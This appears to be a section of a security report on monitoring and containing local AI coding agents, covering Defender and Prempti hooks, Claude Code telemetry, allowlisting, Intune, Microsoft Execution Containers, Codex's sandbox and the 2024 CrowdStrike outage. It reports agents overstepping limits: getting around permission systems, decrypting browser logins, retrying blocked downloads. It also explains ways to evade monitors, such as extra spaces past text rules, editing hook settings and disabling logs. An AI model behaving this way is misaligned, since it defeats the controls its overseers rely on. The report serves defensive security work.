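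*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, lists four supported agents as of November 3: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. OpenClaw wasn't on the list, and the feature still required Microsoft's beta updates, so probably few companies were running it on every machine. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of runtime protection for local agents on Windows, so the list may now be longer. At the same conference, Microsoft also announced controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access.

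Defender can find many more agents than it can check. At launch it could discover more than 20 types on Windows and macOS, including Cursor and Gemini CLI. Shteinberg says it can also report settings such as automatic approval of an agent's actions. A security team could learn that Cursor was running on a laptop with automatic approval turned on, but be unable to check its tool calls through Defender's hooks.

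For agents without hooks, Scalzi describes a separate Defender setting that inspects the agent's network requests. Agents normally encrypt these, so the sensor could check their contents only by copying the text before encryption, as AgentSight does, or by decrypting the traffic on its way out. If neither is possible, Defender can still record what the agent does to the computer, but *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* notes that Defender then has less context and may act only later.

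### What hooks miss

Like Microsoft, CrowdStrike uses hooks. Its *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes a product that checks prompts and tool activity through Claude Code's hooks and can block them. The clearest account of what hooks can't do comes from Prempti, an open-source project that Falco's developers released in May 2026. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, explains how Prempti works.

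When Claude Code is about to use a tool, a hook sends the details to Falco's rule engine, which checks them against its rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" leaves the decision to the user. The default rules deny access to places where programmers keep keys and passwords, whatever the agent's reason for opening them. Prempti can therefore stop some of the overreach that a scan for injected text would miss.

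Prempti checks the actions an agent proposes, but not what happens after they run. In CNCF's example, an agent writes a malicious program in C, compiles it and runs it. Falco's rule engine receives the command "gcc main.c -o main" and then "./main". Neither looks dangerous, and nothing the program does afterwards passes through a hook. CNCF recommends Falco's older kernel monitoring for catching what the program does. The same gap would affect the agent that edits a crontab. A hook could stop the edit, but it wouldn't fire an hour later when cron ran the job.

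| | Hooks | Operating-system events |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the pages the agent read | Included, if the agent has hooks for them | Not included |
| Stopping an action | Before the agent program starts it | In some cases, as a program attempts it |
| Agents covered | Those with hooks that the monitor supports | Any program, though the sensor may not recognise it as an agent |
| What a script does after the agent starts it | Not included | Included |

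A poorly worded rule for tool calls can also miss attacks or block harmless commands. One rule CNCF prints blocks commands that download something and feed it straight into a shell, a common way of running an attacker's code. The rule looks for text such as "| bash" and "| sh". An attacker could get past it by typing two spaces instead of one. It would also block a harmless command that feeds a download into "sha256sum", a tool for checking that a file is intact, because "| sha256sum" begins with "| sh". CISA warned about this weakness of exact-text rules before agents became common.

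When Prempti denies a call, it sends the agent a message explaining why. This might discourage the kind of behaviour Sophos recorded, when Codex tried one download tool after another. But an agent that learns which rule it broke could also look for a command the rule doesn't cover. CNCF gives no evidence of either effect.

### Claude Code's own activity log

Some agents can also export a log of their activity. Claude Code does this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring products accept. The log can help an analyst reconstruct what happened, but it can't block the agent's actions.

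Anthropic divides the export into three parts, each with its own setting. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of sessions and their cost. Events record individual prompts, model requests and tool results. Traces, which are still in beta, link each prompt to the model requests and tool calls it led to, and show how long each took.

Events are probably the most useful part for an investigator. Every event that follows from one prompt has the same identifier, so an analyst can find everything that prompt set off. Each tool call has its own identifier, which Anthropic also passes to hooks, so a company can match its log to its hook-based monitor's decisions.

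By default, though, the events contain very little of what the agent read or wrote:

| Event | In the log once events are on | Needs a further setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Time and length | The text |
| Model's reply | Length and the model's name | The text |
| Tool result | Tool name, success or failure, duration, size, and whether a person or a setting approved it | The command, other arguments and the full error message |
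| Refusal by the model | The fact that the model refused | The category, such as "cyber" |

Suppose a hijacked Claude Code printed the user's private key. With the default settings, the log would show that the shell tool ran successfully, how long it took and how many bytes it returned, but not the command it ran.

Turning on the details helps, but gaps remain. Anthropic says Claude Code cuts off any argument longer than 512 characters in its general record of tool inputs, so the end of a long script could be missing. Traces can hold up to 60 KB for each item by default. Reply events leave out the model's reasoning even when the reply text is recorded. A program the agent starts adds its own records to the trace only if it supports the standard, and attackers have no reason to make their malware do so.

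The refusal events could help detect deliberate misuse, which scans for prompt injection aren't meant to catch. Several refusals in the "cyber" category from one employee's account would give a security team reason to look closer, although a security tester might trigger them during ordinary work.

A company also has to stop other people from switching the log off. Administrators can fix the address that Claude Code sends its log to, but by default a developer can still turn events off. A project's settings can too, unless the company's managed settings or the way the user starts Claude Code overrides them, although Anthropic prevents them from redirecting the log or adding content to it. Opening a malicious project from the internet could therefore disable the log just when the security team needs it. Administrators can prevent this by locking the setting that selects where events go, as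 well as the address.

### No published error rates

Neither Microsoft's documentation for runtime protection nor CNCF's account of Prempti gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, which is a big gap for checks that can block people's work.

The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. At the invented company whose agents run 400,000 commands a day, Defender would scan each tool call and each response, or about 800,000 items a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, there would be 80 false alarms a day, and in block mode each one would interrupt somebody. Security staff might get more false alarms than other employees, because they often read pages that quote malicious prompts as examples.

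A company can estimate its false-alarm rate in audit mode. It could test for missed attacks by putting hidden instructions on a web page and asking an agent to read the page. But a good result is only weak evidence that Defender would stop a determined attacker, who can also get a copy of Defender and reword the hidden text until Defender misses it. The attacker in Sophos' report tested malware against endpoint products in much the same way.

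### Can a hijacked agent switch off its own checks?

Hernández and Lo Prete object to relying on the controls built into agents, such as permission prompts and limits on files. The agent's own code enforces these controls inside its own process, so a manipulated agent may switch them off as part of the attack. They say that agents in recent incidents have read sensitive files despite such limits, got around their own permission systems or changed their settings to gain more access. They prefer to monitor agents from the kernel, where the agent can't interfere, although they acknowledge that the prompt injection itself isn't visible there.

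Hooks partly answer this objection, because software outside the agent makes the decision. Prompt injection changes the model's output, not the agent program's code. A hijacked model can generate a tool call to read a private key, but a prompt can't make Falco's fixed rules allow it. The model also can't simply remove the hook with a tool call, because that call goes through the hook first. Prempti's default rules include one for attempts to disable the agent's own sandbox.

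But the agent program still has to call the hook, describe the action accurately and follow the answer. A change to its settings could break this. CrowdStrike, for example, sets up its check by adding a few lines to Claude Code's settings file. If the user can edit that file, so can a program that the agent has written and started, and the hook would receive only the command that starts it, such as "./main". Prempti runs with ordinary privileges, so the same program could presumably shut it down. The hook would then allow or refuse actions, depending on what it does when it gets no answer.

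Defender is better protected, but its tamper protection covers Defender's own setting and can't force an agent program to call the hook. Attackers can also use hooks, because they can run commands automatically. CNCF lists planting a hook as a way to keep a foothold on a machine, and Prempti has default rules against it.

So the objection is right about controls that the agent enforces alone, and partly right about hooks. A hook is well suited to stopping a hijacked model before it has run any code of its own. Once such code is running, a hook is much less reliable, and a company needs a sensor that doesn't depend on the agent. Sysdig seems to see value in both, since it announced Prempti, its new open-source project, two months after Hernández and Lo Prete published their objection.

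A company that runs both the hook and the sensor can use one to check the other. Most shells that Claude Code starts should have a matching tool call in the hook's records. If the sensor records a shell with no matching call, someone may have disabled the hook. Claude Code also starts some commands for its own purposes, such as reading its login from a Mac's password store, but a security team could learn to recognise these exceptions.

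## From approved programs to limits on what agents can reach

Hooks and sensors check an agent's actions one by one. A company can also decide in advance which programs may run on its computers, and which files and network addresses an agent may use. It can set these limits without working out what each action is for, which is the hardest part of monitoring.

### Rolling out an allowlist

Suppose a company wants to allowlist the 200 computers in its accounts department. Windows has a built-in feature for this, App Control for Business. Sedgewick and colleagues, in their allowlisting guide for NIST, recommend a gradual rollout. With App Control it might go like this:

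1. The IT staff take an inventory by scanning a clean computer that has everything the department uses. They approve most programs by publisher. An old payroll program has no signature, so they approve it by file hash.
2. They run App Control in audit mode for a full cycle of the department's work, because one month could miss a tax program that accountants use once a quarter.
3. They switch on enforcement for a few computers and then for the rest. App Control now refuses to start anything that isn't on the list.
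4. They deal with exceptions. When an accountant needs a new program, someone checks it and adds it to a supplemental policy, which extends the main list. App Control can also automatically approve whatever a trusted installer, such as the company's own software management tool, puts on a computer.

After a few months, requests for new programs should be rare. The IT staff then have time to check each one, and an attempt to start an unlisted program is a useful warning.

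### Approved interpreters and new code

A coding agent doesn't fit this routine, because it keeps writing code nobody has seen before. Suppose the same company approves Codex for its programmers, along with Git, Python and a C compiler. A programmer asks Codex to rename a few hundred image files, so Codex writes a Python script and runs it. App Control checks Python's signature and lets it start, but doesn't check the script. By approving Python, the company has in effect approved every script Python can run, including one that uploads the user's private keys.

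The result depends on what kind of code the agent writes:

| What the agent runs | What App Control checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Git, from an approved publisher | Git's signature | It runs |
| A new Python script | Python's signature, but not the script | It runs |
| A new PowerShell script, with script rules on | The script | It runs in a restricted mode |
| A new program compiled from C | The new program | App Control blocks it |

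PowerShell's restricted mode removes many functions that attackers rely on. But an agent that can't do something in PowerShell may well try it in Python, just as Codex switched from one download tool to another on a Sophos customer's machine.

In CNCF's example, an agent compiles a malicious C program that hooks miss. App Control would block it because the new program has no signature and its hash isn't on the approved list. But it would also block every harmless program that a C programmer compiles, which may be dozens a day. The company could approve everything in the programmers' build folders, but then the agent could run anything it saved there. The company would also have to switch off the App Control check that ignores approvals for folders ordinary users can write to.

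An allowlist still gives a company some control over which agents run. If Codex is the only agent on the list, App Control can block other agents that come as separate programs, but it can do little to stop a home-made agent that is only a Python script.

### Intune's list of unwanted software

Microsoft has also added controls for agents to Intune, the service that many companies use to manage their employees' computers. *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (Microsoft, November 2026) describes one of these controls, the software compliance policy, which is in public preview. The policy is closer to a blocklist than an allowlist, because the administrator names the unwanted programs and Intune accepts the rest. A computer with an unwanted program loses access to the company's resources, but the program can still run.

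The administrator identifies a program by the product code in its Windows installer or, for a Microsoft Store app, by its package name. If Intune finds that program on a computer, it marks the computer non-compliant. Conditional Access, a set of rules about who can open company resources and from which devices, can then block the whole computer from those resources, even while the agent is idle.

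Suppose an employee installs a banned agent on a laptop on Friday and forgets about it. On Monday, the employee can't open company email or shared files on that laptop. The administrator can write a message explaining why. After removing the agent, the employee can request a new check immediately, and access can return once Intune confirms that the laptop meets the rules.

This is a heavy penalty for an unused program, and administrators can't apply it directly to many agents. In the preview, they can't select editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, the main source of JavaScript software. Coding agents often come in these forms, as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do. An employee who had to remove an agent's desktop app could perhaps install its command-line version and get the laptop's access back. An administrator could block an agent that is an editor extension by banning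 the editor, but that would also lock out programmers who use the editor without the agent.

Microsoft can find more agents than administrators can name in this policy. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), administrators can now discover 60 types of local agent on Windows, including Claude Code and Codex. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) likes the approach because companies already use the same chain of checks for outdated operating systems and unencrypted disks. But Burgerhout notes that Microsoft's summary doesn't explain how discovery works or what counts as an agent, and would test that first.

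A user may also be able to get around a block on their device by going through an AI agent. In *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, Nair (2026) gives the example of a user whose computer has lost access to company email and who asks an agent to fetch something from the inbox. This may work if the agent can still reach the mailbox.

A company would usually prefer to cut off the agent and let the employee keep working. To do that, its systems have to distinguish the agent's activity from the employee's, which is difficult while both use the same account.

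### Process isolation and session isolation

Containment lets an approved agent run, but the operating system enforces limits on the files and network connections it can use. Microsoft previewed its version, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026 and made it generally available on October 7. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says containment is needed because "an agent cannot be its own security authority."

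The announcement's example is a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files, and may need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs. It might change that configuration to finish faster, and break the live site. With MXC, the agent's developer can declare that the agent may write to the site's files but only read the configuration. Windows then blocks any attempt to change the configuration, whether it comes from the model, a plug-in or a script the agent has just written.

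A developer can put a single command, a tool or the whole agent inside a container. The container's policy lists the files and network destinations that code inside it can reach. The policy can also restrict access to the clipboard and the display, according to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026). It has to allow the tools the task needs, such as Python or a compiler, because a container with access only to the project couldn't run the project's tests.

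Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of container:

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Quick tasks, such as a coding agent's commands | Long-running work and agents that need their own desktop |
| Where the agent works | In the user's own session | In a separate Windows session |
| Account | The user's | The agent's own |
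| What it separates | Files and network addresses outside the policy | Also the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse |

Process isolation suits coding agents because it starts quickly and the agent works alongside the programmer. It makes monitoring harder, though, because the programmer and the agent share an account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that Windows can tag an agent's processes to show where they came from, so a sensor would not have to recognise agents by their file paths and parent processes.

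Session isolation makes the distinction much clearer. Windows gives the agent its own account, either local or from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and attributes everything in the session to that account. Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, so agents that click through applications would have to wait.

Giving the agent a separate account could help an investigator trace scheduled jobs, which the process tree doesn't connect to the agent. A job the agent scheduled would normally run under its account, and the log would show this without AgentLoupe's labels.

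Giving the agent its own account also limits what it can do. In Sophos' data, Claude Code decrypted logins saved in the user's browser, which an agent with its own account generally couldn't do. The user would instead have to sign the agent in to each website it needs, which is less convenient but makes giving it access a deliberate choice.

Still, an account only identifies the agent. Elastic's researchers couldn't have learned from such an account who had asked Claude Code to open the tunnel on the programmer's Mac.

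### One request within the ceiling and one beyond it

Developers decide what each container needs, but a company may not want to leave the limits entirely to them. Intune's agent containment policy lets an administrator set the maximum access that an agent using MXC can have. For each folder, the administrator chooses no access, read-only access or read and write access. The policy also controls whether the agent can make network connections, within the computer or to the outside. It can apply to one agent or to every MXC agent that Microsoft knows about.

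Microsoft gives the example of a ceiling that lets an agent work in a project folder but denies it a folder of credentials. Suppose a programmer called Ana is building an online shop, and her company sets this ceiling for Codex:

- C:\Projects\Shop: read and write
- C:\Users\Ana\Keys: no access

Ana asks Codex to fix a failing test. Codex sends Windows a request for a container that can read and write in the Shop folder. Windows confirms that the request is within the ceiling and creates the container. Codex runs the test there and corrects the code.

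The next test fails because it can't log in to a payment service. To look for a password, Codex asks Windows for a container that can write to the Shop folder and read the Keys folder. This exceeds the ceiling, so Windows refuses, apparently turning down the whole request rather than creating a container without access to the Keys folder. Microsoft says the agent gets enough information back to adjust, so Codex could ask again for the Shop folder alone, or tell Ana that the test needs a password.

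Now suppose Codex doesn't ask, and instead runs a script in the first container that tries to open a file in the Keys folder. That fails too, because the container never had access to the folder. The script would presumably get the same kind of error as any program that tries to open a file without permission.

Windows would refuse Codex's request for the keys whether Codex was trying to fix the test or following a web page's instructions to steal them. An EDR rule for stolen credentials can't distinguish these cases either, but an analyst has to investigate its alarms, whereas the limit on Codex's access has already kept the keys safe.

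A limit on access also covers every tool the agent might use. At one Sophos customer, Codex tried to download Python with two Windows utilities. Both would have failed in a container with no outside connections, and the company would then have had to allow access to python.org or install Python for the programmer.

### Choosing the limits in audit mode

An administrator needs to set limits that are strict enough to offer real protection but still let people work. MXC has an audit mode that records which resources a program tries to use, so developers can write a realistic policy. Burgerhout reports that a learning and permissive mode is now generally available in Windows. He thinks it deserves more attention because companies don't want to discover on the first day that they have blocked something a developer tool needs.

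This resembles the trial period for an allowlist, but it is riskier. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) warns that MXC's audit mode turns off the sandbox's protection, so nobody should use it with untrusted code. An agent that read a malicious web page during the trial could carry out any instructions on the page, including stealing files, and the log would record those files as ones the agent needs. It would be safer to run the trial on a test machine with known tasks and no real passwords.

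Folder limits should at least be easier to learn than which system calls are normal, because very different tasks often use the same project folder. A programmer might give an agent a hundred tasks in a month without needing a new folder for any of them. The limits would mainly need to change when someone starts a new project or a task requires a new outside service.

### Agents the ceiling doesn't cover

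At first, the Intune ceiling covers only process containers and only two of the 60 agent types Microsoft can discover, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Spcnet.it reported in October that several other products already supported MXC, including the app builder Replit, and that Microsoft had announced that Claude Code would follow. But MXC support only means that a developer can use containers, so a product may have it before the administrator's ceiling applies to it.

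The ceiling is also new. Microsoft's November guide explains how to set it up, but Nair wrote three days later that the policy was still in private preview, so most companies couldn't use it yet. MXC has changed quickly. The June preview didn't support denied folders on Windows, and Microsoft warned against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary. According to CodeReport Global, process containers on Windows now officially require Windows 11 24H2 or later.

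Windows checks the ceiling on an agent's access when the agent requests a container. An agent that doesn't support MXC never makes that request, so it keeps all the user's permissions unless something else restricts it. Allowlisting could help, since a company could approve only agents it can contain. But this would again miss home-made agents, and the company would have to ban some agents that programmers like, regardless of how dangerous those agents are.

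### Harm inside the permitted folders

An agent can still do damage within a well-chosen limit. In the example, Codex could delete all the work Ana has done on the shop since she last saved a copy elsewhere. Windows would allow this because permission to write to a folder includes permission to delete the files in it.

Secrets are often in the project folder too, like the .env file in Microsoft's example of prompt injection. Denying access to a separate credentials folder wouldn't protect that file. Blocking outside connections would help more, but many tasks need at least one. A sample policy from Spcnet.it blocks all network access except to npm's package registry. That registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a hijacked agent could perhaps publish the secrets there in a package, using a login supplied by the attacker.

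A more subtle problem is that other people and programs use what the agent writes. Suppose hidden instructions get Codex to add a few lines to the shop's build script. Those lines can't open the Keys folder from inside the container. But when Ana later runs the build herself outside any container, they run with all her permissions, and the attacker gets the keys even though the container worked as intended.

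OpenAI seems to have had this kind of attack in mind when it designed a sandbox for Codex on Windows. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox protects sensitive paths such as the folders where Git keeps its own data. Git can automatically run scripts stored there, so an agent that could change them could plant a command for the programmer to trigger later. Build scripts and tests are much harder to protect this way because programmers often ask the agent to change them.

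Local limits don't control what an agent does inside online services either. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox can block a connection to GitHub or a cloud service, but can't restrict which changes a logged-in account may make there. If an agent may connect to the company's sales database and has a login that can delete customer records, the sandbox won't stop it from deleting them. The company would have to give the agent a login with fewer rights.

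Isolation itself can also fail, and Microsoft cites models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding containers with stronger, hardware-backed separation.

### The sandbox that comes with Codex

Some agent developers had built their own containment before MXC existed. When Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with reduced permissions. OpenAI explains that child processes inherit these limits, so if Codex starts a shell and the shell starts a script, the script has the same limits as the shell.

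Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that on Linux it used Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files, and seccomp, which filters system calls and can therefore block network connections. On both systems, Codex could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default.

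Windows had no equally suitable tool, so OpenAI built one. According to InfoQ, the setup creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and Codex runs its commands under them. Firewall rules can then control each account's network access. OpenAI needed the accounts to enforce its limits, but they also help analysts, who can see that a process running under CodexSandboxOffline came from Codex and not from the programmer.

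OpenAI's sandbox technology is similar to Microsoft's. MXC also uses Seatbelt on macOS, and its default on Linux is Bubblewrap, which OpenAI also names as a suitable tool. The two differ more in who can change the limits. OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls that work together. Codex works without interruption inside the sandbox, and the approval policy sets when it must ask before going outside. With Intune, the administrator sets a maximum that the programmer's approval shouldn't be able to raise.

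One reason to let the programmer decide is that Ana, unlike an administrator, knows whether a test needs a payment password. But she may approve a request without reading it, or turn off the prompts. A company could reasonably let programmers approve most requests and reserve the ceiling for a few places, such as password stores, that an agent almost never needs.

Limits on reading can differ too. Gadget Hacks warns that an agent free to read a programmer's home folder, including keys and stored credentials, is still a serious risk if someone manipulates it into sending the contents out through an approved connection. Codex's default limits on writing and network access make this theft harder, but denying access to the Keys folder, as in Ana's case, prevents the agent from reading the keys at all.

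Both designs partly answer Hernández and Lo Prete's objection to controls that agents enforce themselves, because the operating system enforces the limits once a command is running in a sandbox. But, like hooks, the limits still depend on the agent program, which has to run the command in the sandbox. If malware has altered the program, or the user has started it with the sandbox turned off, the limits may never apply.

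### What refused requests tell a monitor

Containment can make monitoring easier, though it doesn't replace it. If contained agents can't open the company's password stores, most false alarms from agents reading them for harmless reasons would stop, and analysts would no longer have to work out why an agent had read one. If a sensor still recorded an agent reading a password store, either the agent was running outside its container or the containment had failed, and both would need immediate attention.

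Access refusals are a new source of evidence. A refusal shows that the agent asked for, or tried to use, something outside its limits, but not why. The agent may have followed hidden instructions or made a poor plan. Often the administrator will have forgotten to allow a folder that the task needed.

Most refusals will probably come from harmless commands. Suppose one harmless command in 1,000 hits a limit at the invented company whose agents run 400,000 commands a day. That gives about 400 refusals a day. Even if all four of the day's harmful commands are also refused, only about 1% of refusals come from an attack. This is as bad as the least accurate rule in the table on false alarms, but the consequences are much less serious because Windows has already stopped these actions. Analysts can review the refusals in groups the next morning instead of rushing to each one.

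If a group contains 90 refusals for one folder of test data, the administrator has probably set the ceiling too low. A single request for the Keys folder deserves more attention, especially if the agent had just read a web page.

The number of attempts is weaker evidence, because harmless agents also keep trying after a block. The agent's next request is probably more useful. If Codex can't open the Keys folder and then asks for only the Shop folder, it has adjusted as Microsoft intends. If it instead tries the browser's saved logins and then another folder of private keys, it is looking for credentials wherever it can find them. An analyst should then read the transcript, whether the cause is an attacker or an overeager attempt to fix a test.

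The security team can do this only if it gets the records. Gadget Hacks says that Codex can log prompts, tool calls, approval decisions and the network connections that its sandbox allowed or denied. An analyst could use this log to trace a denied connection back to the prompt before it. MXC can send diagnostic events to Windows' tracing system, where a sensor could presumably collect them.

An attack that stays within the limits produces no refusals. If hidden instructions get Codex to add a back door to the shop's payment page, Codex needs to change only the Shop folder, which it is allowed to do. To catch that, the company still needs a record of the agent's changes and someone to review the code before the shop goes live.

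## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and access to the operating system

To monitor its AI agents, a company usually has to install software on every machine where they run, and that software can often block their actions. A fault in it can cause more harm than most attacks. On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, crashed millions of Windows computers.

### How a rule update crashed 8.5 million computers

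Part of Falcon's sensor runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code only in new releases, but it sends out detection rules much more often, as small data files. This lets it respond to a new kind of attack without changing the code.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault was in a type of rule that the company had introduced in February 2024. These rules detect attacks that misuse named pipes and other channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Each rule could check 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard for the 21st piece. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never read the missing one.

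At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st item in a list. The next time Windows notified a sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20 and tried to read an invalid memory address. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart the way an application can.

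Several checks had missed the fault. CrowdStrike wrote its software for validating new rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 items, and the rules in the company's automated tests all had a wildcard for the 21st item. Microsoft's certification tests cover each new release of the sensor with the rule files that exist at the time, so they couldn't cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote later.

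Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. But many of the affected computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024) reported that airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and businesses couldn't process card payments. Geller (2026) puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

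CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers manual steps for repairing these machines.

McKinsey's *What should you be asking your team after the CrowdStrike outage?* describes how staff repaired the affected machines. They first restarted a laptop several times, hoping it would fetch the corrected file. If that failed, someone had to start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Encrypted drives made this harder. For machines in the cloud, administrators could restore a copy saved before 04:09, or detach the disk, repair it and attach it again. By July 29, about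 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

### Releasing rules in stages

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. The crashes began so quickly that a trial on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a small group of machines, then releases them to larger and larger groups, called rings. At each ring it waits and checks the telemetry for crashes, slow performance or a jump in false alarms before it continues. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft now requires gradual releases from companies in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of security software.

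The drawback is that some machines get new protection later. If a new way to hijack an agent appears on Monday, a laptop in the last ring may not get the rule against it until Wednesday. That delay is usually worth accepting for a rule that can block people's work. It is usually also worth accepting for a rule that the kernel has to interpret, even if the rule only records events, because the computers in 2024 crashed while the sensor was evaluating the rule.

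When a company tests rules for agents, the first ring needs to include programmers, and preferably several different agents, because Claude Code and Codex start their commands in different ways. A trial in an accounts department where nobody uses Codex would miss a rule that wrongly stops Codex from running tests. CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault for the same reason, since nothing in them used the broken part.

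### Why security companies had code in the kernel

Microsoft and CrowdStrike give similar reasons for running security software in the kernel. A sensor there has a broad view of the system, is hard to tamper with, can stop a process before it does anything, and can start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It can also be faster, which matters for tasks such as inspecting heavy network traffic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* adds that ransomware can encrypt files using a kind of disk write that is almost impossible to check from user mode.

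Only part of a security product has to run in the kernel, though. Microsoft recommends using a small kernel component to collect events and enforce decisions, and running everything else in user mode, including the code that reads new rules. If Falcon had worked this way, the faulty file would probably have crashed only a program that Windows could restart.

### What Microsoft promised the European Commission

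Before Windows Vista, security companies often modified the kernel. Microsoft added PatchGuard to 64-bit versions of Vista to prevent this. As Stratechery recounts, McAfee and Symantec objected. McAfee's chief executive complained that Microsoft wanted to control both the operating system and its protection, and Symantec took the matter to European regulators.

Microsoft kept PatchGuard but agreed in 2006 to give security companies new, documented interfaces through which their software could request information and services from the kernel. Ben Fathi, who worked on Windows security at Microsoft, said in Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard* that partners had always had access to the kernel. Microsoft objected to their modifying it, partly because each new version of Windows then broke their products.

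In December 2009, as part of a wider settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft formally committed to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and make them available to competing products (Microsoft, 2009). If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could keep the details off its public website but had to license the interface royalty-free to security companies.

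After the 2024 outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that because of this agreement the company couldn't legally close off Windows as Apple had done with its own system. A Commission spokesperson rejected this, telling Armangau that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats as long as it followed competition law. The spokesperson also said Microsoft had never raised a security concern with the Commission, before or after the outage. The Internet Governance Project (2024) describes Microsoft's decision to open Windows as voluntary, but argues that competition policy contributed to the outage by trading some security for easier market entry.

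The wording of the commitment mostly supports the Commission. Microsoft promised equal treatment, and the text doesn't mention the kernel. If Microsoft moved its own security products out of the kernel, it could apparently require CrowdStrike to move too. But it couldn't keep Defender in the kernel and deny everyone else the interfaces Defender uses.

Microsoft could also have ended the commitment at any time from December 2019, with a year's notice. The spokesman's statement suggests that in 2024 the company still considered itself bound. But closing the kernel to security products would have been difficult even without the commitment, because Windows didn't yet offer them an adequate alternative. In August 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that significant work remained before a robust product could work without a kernel driver.

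### The Windows endpoint security platform

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss alternatives. In June 2025, it announced a private preview of interfaces that would let their products run in user mode, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025). These interfaces, called the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

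With the platform, Windows handles the work inside the kernel, and the security company's sensor runs as a program in user mode. Microsoft's *What's next* names four areas that the first release covers:

- Files.
- Processes.
- The registry, a database where Windows and many programs keep their settings.
- Object Manager, the part of Windows that keeps track of internal resources and controls access to them.

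Windows notifies the sensor of relevant events in these areas, and the sensor can block them. Suppose a coding agent runs a PowerShell script that tries to put a file in the startup folder, as Cursor did on a Sophos customer's machine. The platform could notify a sensor of the attempt, and the sensor could block it through Windows, without the security company running any code in the kernel.

The platform also includes recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system if a sensor or one of its rules causes a problem while Windows is starting. During the 2024 outage, people often had to restore systems by hand.

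Microsoft's announcement gives dates for the first products:

| Company | Product | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender (preview) | First quarter of 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
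| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Vendors that adopt the platform may still keep code in the kernel. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have. Bitdefender describes it as an alternative foundation outside the kernel. CrowdStrike also had a practical reason to keep its driver when it wrote its *Tech Analysis*. It shipped a single kernel-level sensor for all versions of Windows, and some customers still used Windows 7.

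Experts who spoke to Geller in March 2026 doubted that security products could leave the kernel entirely. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows' design, said user-mode software learns about a new process only after it has started, so a short-lived malicious program could finish before anything stopped it. The ability to block events seems intended to solve this, but the sensor still has to decide quickly. Tony Anscombe of ESET warned that customers might turn protections off if their computers slowed down.

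The consultant Jeff Tang warned that a user-mode sensor could be tampered with, because it runs at the same level as the malware it is meant to stop. Windows can give security programs special protection that makes them less exposed to tampering than ordinary applications. Anscombe expects some security software to run in user mode and some to stay in the kernel.

### macOS and Linux

Apple started moving security products out of the macOS kernel in 2019 with its Endpoint Security framework, which passes events to programs in user mode. CrowdStrike uses this framework on Macs. On Linux, it uses eBPF, which still runs some code in the kernel but makes a crash less likely.

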